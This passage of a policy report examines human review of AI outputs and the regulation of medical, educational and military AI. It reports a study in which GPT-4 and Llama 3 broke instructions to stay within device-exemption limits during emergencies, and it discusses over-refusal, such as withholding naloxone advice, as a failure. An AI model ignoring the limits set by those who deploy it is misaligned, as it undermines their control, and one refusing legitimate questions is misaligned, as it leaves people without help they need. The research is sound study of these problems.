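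Penda's clinics in Nairobi avoided the dilemma by having clinicians decide before the model commented. This didn't save the clinicians time, but they had already done the analysis they needed to judge the model's comments.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest figures on over-reliance. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

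| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A hospital would be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. If a product was wrong on 5% and radiologists reacted the same way, its errors would lower the inexperienced group's overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points and the very experienced group's by about 2. But radiologists might catch a smaller share of a more accurate product's errors because they trusted it more.

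This experiment weakens the contrast Relins and Birks draw, because the suggestion was a single category on a fixed scale, the kind of output they consider reviewable. Fluent text may make over-reliance worse, but none of the studies covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested that directly.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of wrong advice from a language model. Forty-four physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put mistakes into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The lower score covers all six cases, so the effect on the three with altered advice was probably larger.

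Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate when given wrong advice than when working without help. The review also reports that people defer more to a system when its answers are harder to verify, as Relins and Birks would expect. Explanations do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

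Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Adding a human reviewer therefore does not guarantee a better result than the model or the reviewer could achieve alone.

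Two trials are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from a system called AMIE. They caught most of them, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% figure relies on the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they failed to notice.

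*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians in ordinary care copied from a chatbot. The researchers trained a program to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with the consultation, and the program did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial cannot show how often the physicians would have caught it.

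### Conditions for a real review

Reviewers need four things:

- **Time.** Managers should time some careful reviews and set each reviewer's workload accordingly. The 20 seconds per person that Israeli officers reported spending on Lavender's suspects was too short to examine any evidence.
- **Independent evidence.** The reviewer should see the original X-ray, script or message, and preferably record an answer before seeing the system's. The Doctors Not AI Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in September 2026, would apply a similar rule to health insurers. As ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* explains, only a licensed clinician who had independently assessed the case could refuse cover for treatment as medically unnecessary.
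- **Authority to refuse.** A reviewer must be able to reject an output without asking a superior or suffering for the delay.
- **A measured override rate.** The institution should record how often reviewers reject the system's output, and how often they are right to do so.

The rate at which reviewers override a system can show that review is failing, but not that it is working. Suppose tests have shown that a system errs in 5% of cases, or about 50 in 1,000. If reviewers reject only 20 of those 1,000 outputs, at least about 30 errors have got through. If they reject 50, some or all of those may be correct outputs, in which case just as many errors have got through.

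An institution can measure how often reviewers catch errors by mixing deliberately wrong outputs into their work and having software withdraw them before anyone acts on them. A reviewer who catches 45 of 60 has a catch rate of 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, including omissions, because obvious mistakes would overstate how well the reviewer catches real ones.

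### Approval by intended purpose

Regulators usually approve a product for a stated purpose. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker's statements to customers are important evidence of that intent. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a single marketing claim can change a product's regulatory status even if the technology stays the same.

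Approving software for its declared purpose works for a program that reads mammograms, because nobody will use it for anything else. General-purpose models are different. Their suppliers tell people not to use them for clinical decisions, but *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that the public increasingly does. A supplier can therefore have millions of users asking for medical advice without declaring a medical purpose or showing a regulator how often the advice is wrong.

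Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. They want the FDA to regulate it as one. OpenAI says the product is designed to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

A regulator should not rely on a disclaimer alone to decide whether a product needs regulation. It could also look at what the product does when someone asks it for a diagnosis. Regulating every product that people consult about their health would go too far, since that would include search engines and textbooks.

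### Weissman's test of device-like advice

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a general model from behaving like a medical device. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians from the device rules. In outline, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
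2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations, as opposed to directing treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Under the FDA guidance in force at the time, software that gave a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, or advice in an emergency, counted as a medical device. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to stay within the exemption from device regulation. They asked each model about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and then about the same emergency with a plea from a desperate intern added. They used five medical settings and repeated each set of requests five times. In a second round, they added 48 examples from the FDA's guidance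 to the instructions.

The table shows how many of the final answers were device-like.

| Request | GPT-4, short instructions | GPT-4, with examples | Llama 3, short instructions | Llama 3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Emergency, with the intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The models could follow the rule when nothing was urgent but often broke it in an emergency, even without being tricked. Some of the advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their list includes Llama 3's suggestion of aspirin for an acute stroke. Aspirin can be dangerous before a scan has ruled out bleeding in the brain.

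Each percentage comes from only 25 answers, and both models are now old. The test measured whether the models gave a certain kind of advice, not whether the advice harmed anyone. If a model followed its instructions and refused to tell a bystander to give naloxone for an overdose, the patient might die. The researchers suggest that regulators may need a separate category for software used by bystanders, and possibly a way to approve general decision support without listing each disease. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety of a system approved so broadly.

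The results show that telling a chatbot to stay outside the medical rules isn't enough to keep it there. The supplier would have to add a restriction that works independently of the model, or accept that the product gives medical advice and test it accordingly.

### The FDA's rules for decision support and generative AI

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software and relaxed one of the limits that Weissman and colleagues had tested. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. A supplier can therefore offer a doctor more definite advice without first showing the FDA how often it is wrong. To qualify, the software must still let the doctor review the basis for its recommendation, and this condition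 is now more important. A doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline the software cites, even if she can't discover how the model chose it, but she has much less chance to make that check in an emergency.

In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency did not settle whether it already has the legal authority to do everything the paper discusses.

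*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk on a grid with two axes. The first is what the software does, in four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Of two tools that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

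Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives further examples. Advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as information. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general facts can end with a recommendation. This approach is a sensible answer to the problem of disclaimers because it judges software by what it tells people to do.

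Testers can't try every question a patient might ask, so the FDA suggests assessing competence, roughly as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. The first stage is a set of laboratory tests covering ten areas. Testers would check, for instance, whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its scope, flags uncertain answers, calculates doses correctly and performs equally well for different groups of patients. Sending everyone to hospital or refusing legitimate questions would count as a failure.

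In the second stage, the manufacturer would confirm the results under clinical conditions. The options range from running the device on old patient records to a randomised trial. One option is to run it alongside normal care while hiding its answers from staff. Such a test would have revealed the Epic sepsis model's weakness before anyone relied on it. The manufacturer would have to test the finished device, not just the underlying model.

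The comparison with doctors has a familiar weakness, since a model may lack abilities that doctors with the same exam score have. Lenz raises the more basic problem that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should decide whether a result is good enough.

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, lists other gaps. The FDA did not explain how the grid relates to its existing device classes or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. It also did not settle which generative AI products count as devices. A general chatbot whose supplier disclaims medical use could therefore avoid both the grid and the tests.

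### Monitoring after approval, and changes to the model

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which earns its living by helping small companies through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch covers only one version and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Lenz notes that the agency has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

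Monitoring is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and holds 50,000 conversations a week. Clinicians who review a random 300 a week would need ten weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, and by then about 500 patients would have received one. A study of 300 patients before launch would probably have missed the problem too. But the manufacturer could test the device on thousands of recorded cases before launch without exposing any patients to it. Monitoring is most useful for faults that appear later, such as those caused by a change to the model.

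A device maker that builds on another company's general model may not control changes to that model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the options the FDA is considering. For some changes, the manufacturer might only have to keep internal records, while others would need the agency's permission first. The FDA could also approve certain kinds of change in advance, as it did for UpDoc's insulin app.

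The paper suggests voluntary "master files" to help with review. A model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model, such as where its training data came from and how it fails on medical questions. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to that file in their own applications, but they would still have to test their devices. This would help small device makers that can't get such information themselves. But developers would have to choose to take part, and one with thousands of customers outside medicine has little reason to document its model's medical failures.

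Comments on the FDA's generative AI medical device framework closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two-axis grid but asked the FDA not to call software a device if it falls outside the legal definition. The agency was still planning to develop its policy in early November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

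Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, has published a draft bill that would specify which AI health products fall under the FDA and which under the federal health-technology office. The bill would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. ExecutiveGov reports that the committee is taking comments on the draft until 1 December, so manufacturers cannot rely on it yet.

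### The World Health Organization's advice

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance in 2024 on large multi-modal models, which are general models that handle several types of data, such as text and images. The WHO advised developers to design these models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy and reliability those tasks need, and to predict and understand possible secondary outcomes. It also advised governments to require independent audits after release.

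This is good advice for a hospital commissioning a tool, but it is harder to apply to the developer of a general model, because the model's selling point is that customers can invent new tasks for it. The WHO cannot compel developers to follow the advice, so a health ministry that agrees with it would have to write it into law or purchasing contracts.

### Education under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also starts from intended purpose, but anticipates that users may change it. It lists four educational uses as high-risk:

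- deciding who gets into an institution or course
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers their teaching
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

Some systems in these areas are exempt from the high-risk rules because they don't materially influence a decision. The law's preamble gives the example of software that checks a teacher's finished marking for departures from her usual pattern. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles individuals. A model that a school uses as a second reader may therefore not be exempt, especially if the second reading can change a mark.

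The provider, normally the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has the heaviest duties. It must manage risks, check its data, test accuracy, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as a school, must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. The people who oversee it must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act mentions automation bias, but doesn't set a minimum time per case or require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

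A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems. If a university starts marking degree essays with a chatbot sold for drafting letters, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The rule fairly puts responsibility on the institution that chose the risky use. But the university may be unable to meet its new duties, because it can't inspect the model or the training data. The original supplier must normally help by sharing information, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore avoid this duty by forbidding the use, even if it knows that many teachers will ignore the ban. It is also unclear how much one teacher has to do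 before the institution has changed the system's purpose, since use can range from pasting in a single essay out of curiosity to marking a whole class that way every week.

The duties for high-risk AI in education were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products already subject to EU safety law to 2 August 2028. Students who sit exams in the summer of 2027 will therefore get their results before the education duties take effect.

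The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. A university may therefore still be subject to the rule if a lecturer approves the software's proposed marks without properly reviewing them.

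These laws do not govern exams in England, where Ofqual's requirement for human judgement applies instead.

### Rules for military use

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, regardless of who supplies the system. If an army later gives the same system to a civilian police force, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one general model to both universities and armies still has duties under the Act for the civilian product.

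The European Union excluded defence from its AI Act mainly because member states are responsible for their own national security and international law already governs armed conflict. These are reasons for separate rules, but they don't show that military systems are safer. An army can use a general-purpose model to choose targets without any of the documentation a university would need to use one for marking essays, unless national law or the army's own procedures require it.

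The main US policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but they generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. It also requires realistic testing.

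Exceptions to the senior review include human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden missile attacks, where people have the least time to correct a mistake, and weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. If a general model proposes a target and an officer accepts it, the weapon may therefore avoid the review, even if the officer accepts almost everything the model proposes. The Pentagon could close this gap by requiring a measurement of how often officers catch the model's mistakes before it treats their approval as a human choice.

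Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. An expert group in Geneva had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement before the November 2026 review conference of a treaty on conventional weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. But its resolutions aren't binding, and the United States and Russia voted against the next resolution in committee in November 2025. By the end of 2025, neither forum had produced a binding treaty.

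Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a chatbot that advises a president during a crisis, because the chatbot does not select or attack targets. The General Assembly's separate discussion of military AI more broadly, which began with a resolution in December 2024, is at an earlier stage. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed a political commitment that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they did not limit the advice those people may take from a machine.

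### One model under three sets of rules

OpenAI sells access to the same family of general-purpose models for all three fields. Since August 2025, EU law has required it, as a model supplier, to document its models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. It must also assess and reduce large-scale risks from its most capable models. These duties apply whatever its customers do with the models, and none requires OpenAI to measure how often a model misdiagnoses a patient or gives an essay the wrong mark.

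The table follows one such model through five uses. The university and the triage company are invented.

| Use | Duties that apply | Duties that do not |
|---|---|---|
| An American doctor asks ChatGPT how to treat a patient | The doctor's professional duty of care | FDA review, unless OpenAI intends the product for such use |
| An American company sells a triage tool for patients built on the model | FDA device rules, which the company must meet for the finished tool | Any duty on OpenAI to file information about the model with the FDA |
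| A university in the EU adopts ChatGPT for marking degree essays | Data-protection law now, and a provider's duties for the university from December 2027 | OpenAI's duty to help, if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses |
| Pentagon staff draft memos with ChatGPT | The department's rules on data and security | The EU AI Act and the directive on autonomous weapons |
| Military analysts ask the model to propose targets | The law of war, and the directive's rules for the weapon itself | The EU AI Act and, if a person selects each target, normally the senior review of autonomous weapons |

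A company selling a triage product must first show a regulator that it works, because the company has declared a medical purpose. A doctor may ask a general-purpose model the same question about the same patient, but no regulator will have seen an error rate for the answer. This lack of review hardly matters when the Pentagon uses the model for memos, but of the uses compared here, it matters most for targeting, where the public has the least access to any tests the department has run.

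An institution can close part of this gap by naming in its contract the decision it wants the model to support and asking the supplier to accept that as an intended purpose. A supplier that agrees will find it hard to claim later that it never meant the product for such work. If the supplier refuses, the institution knows before anyone relies on the system that it alone will have to prove the system safe.
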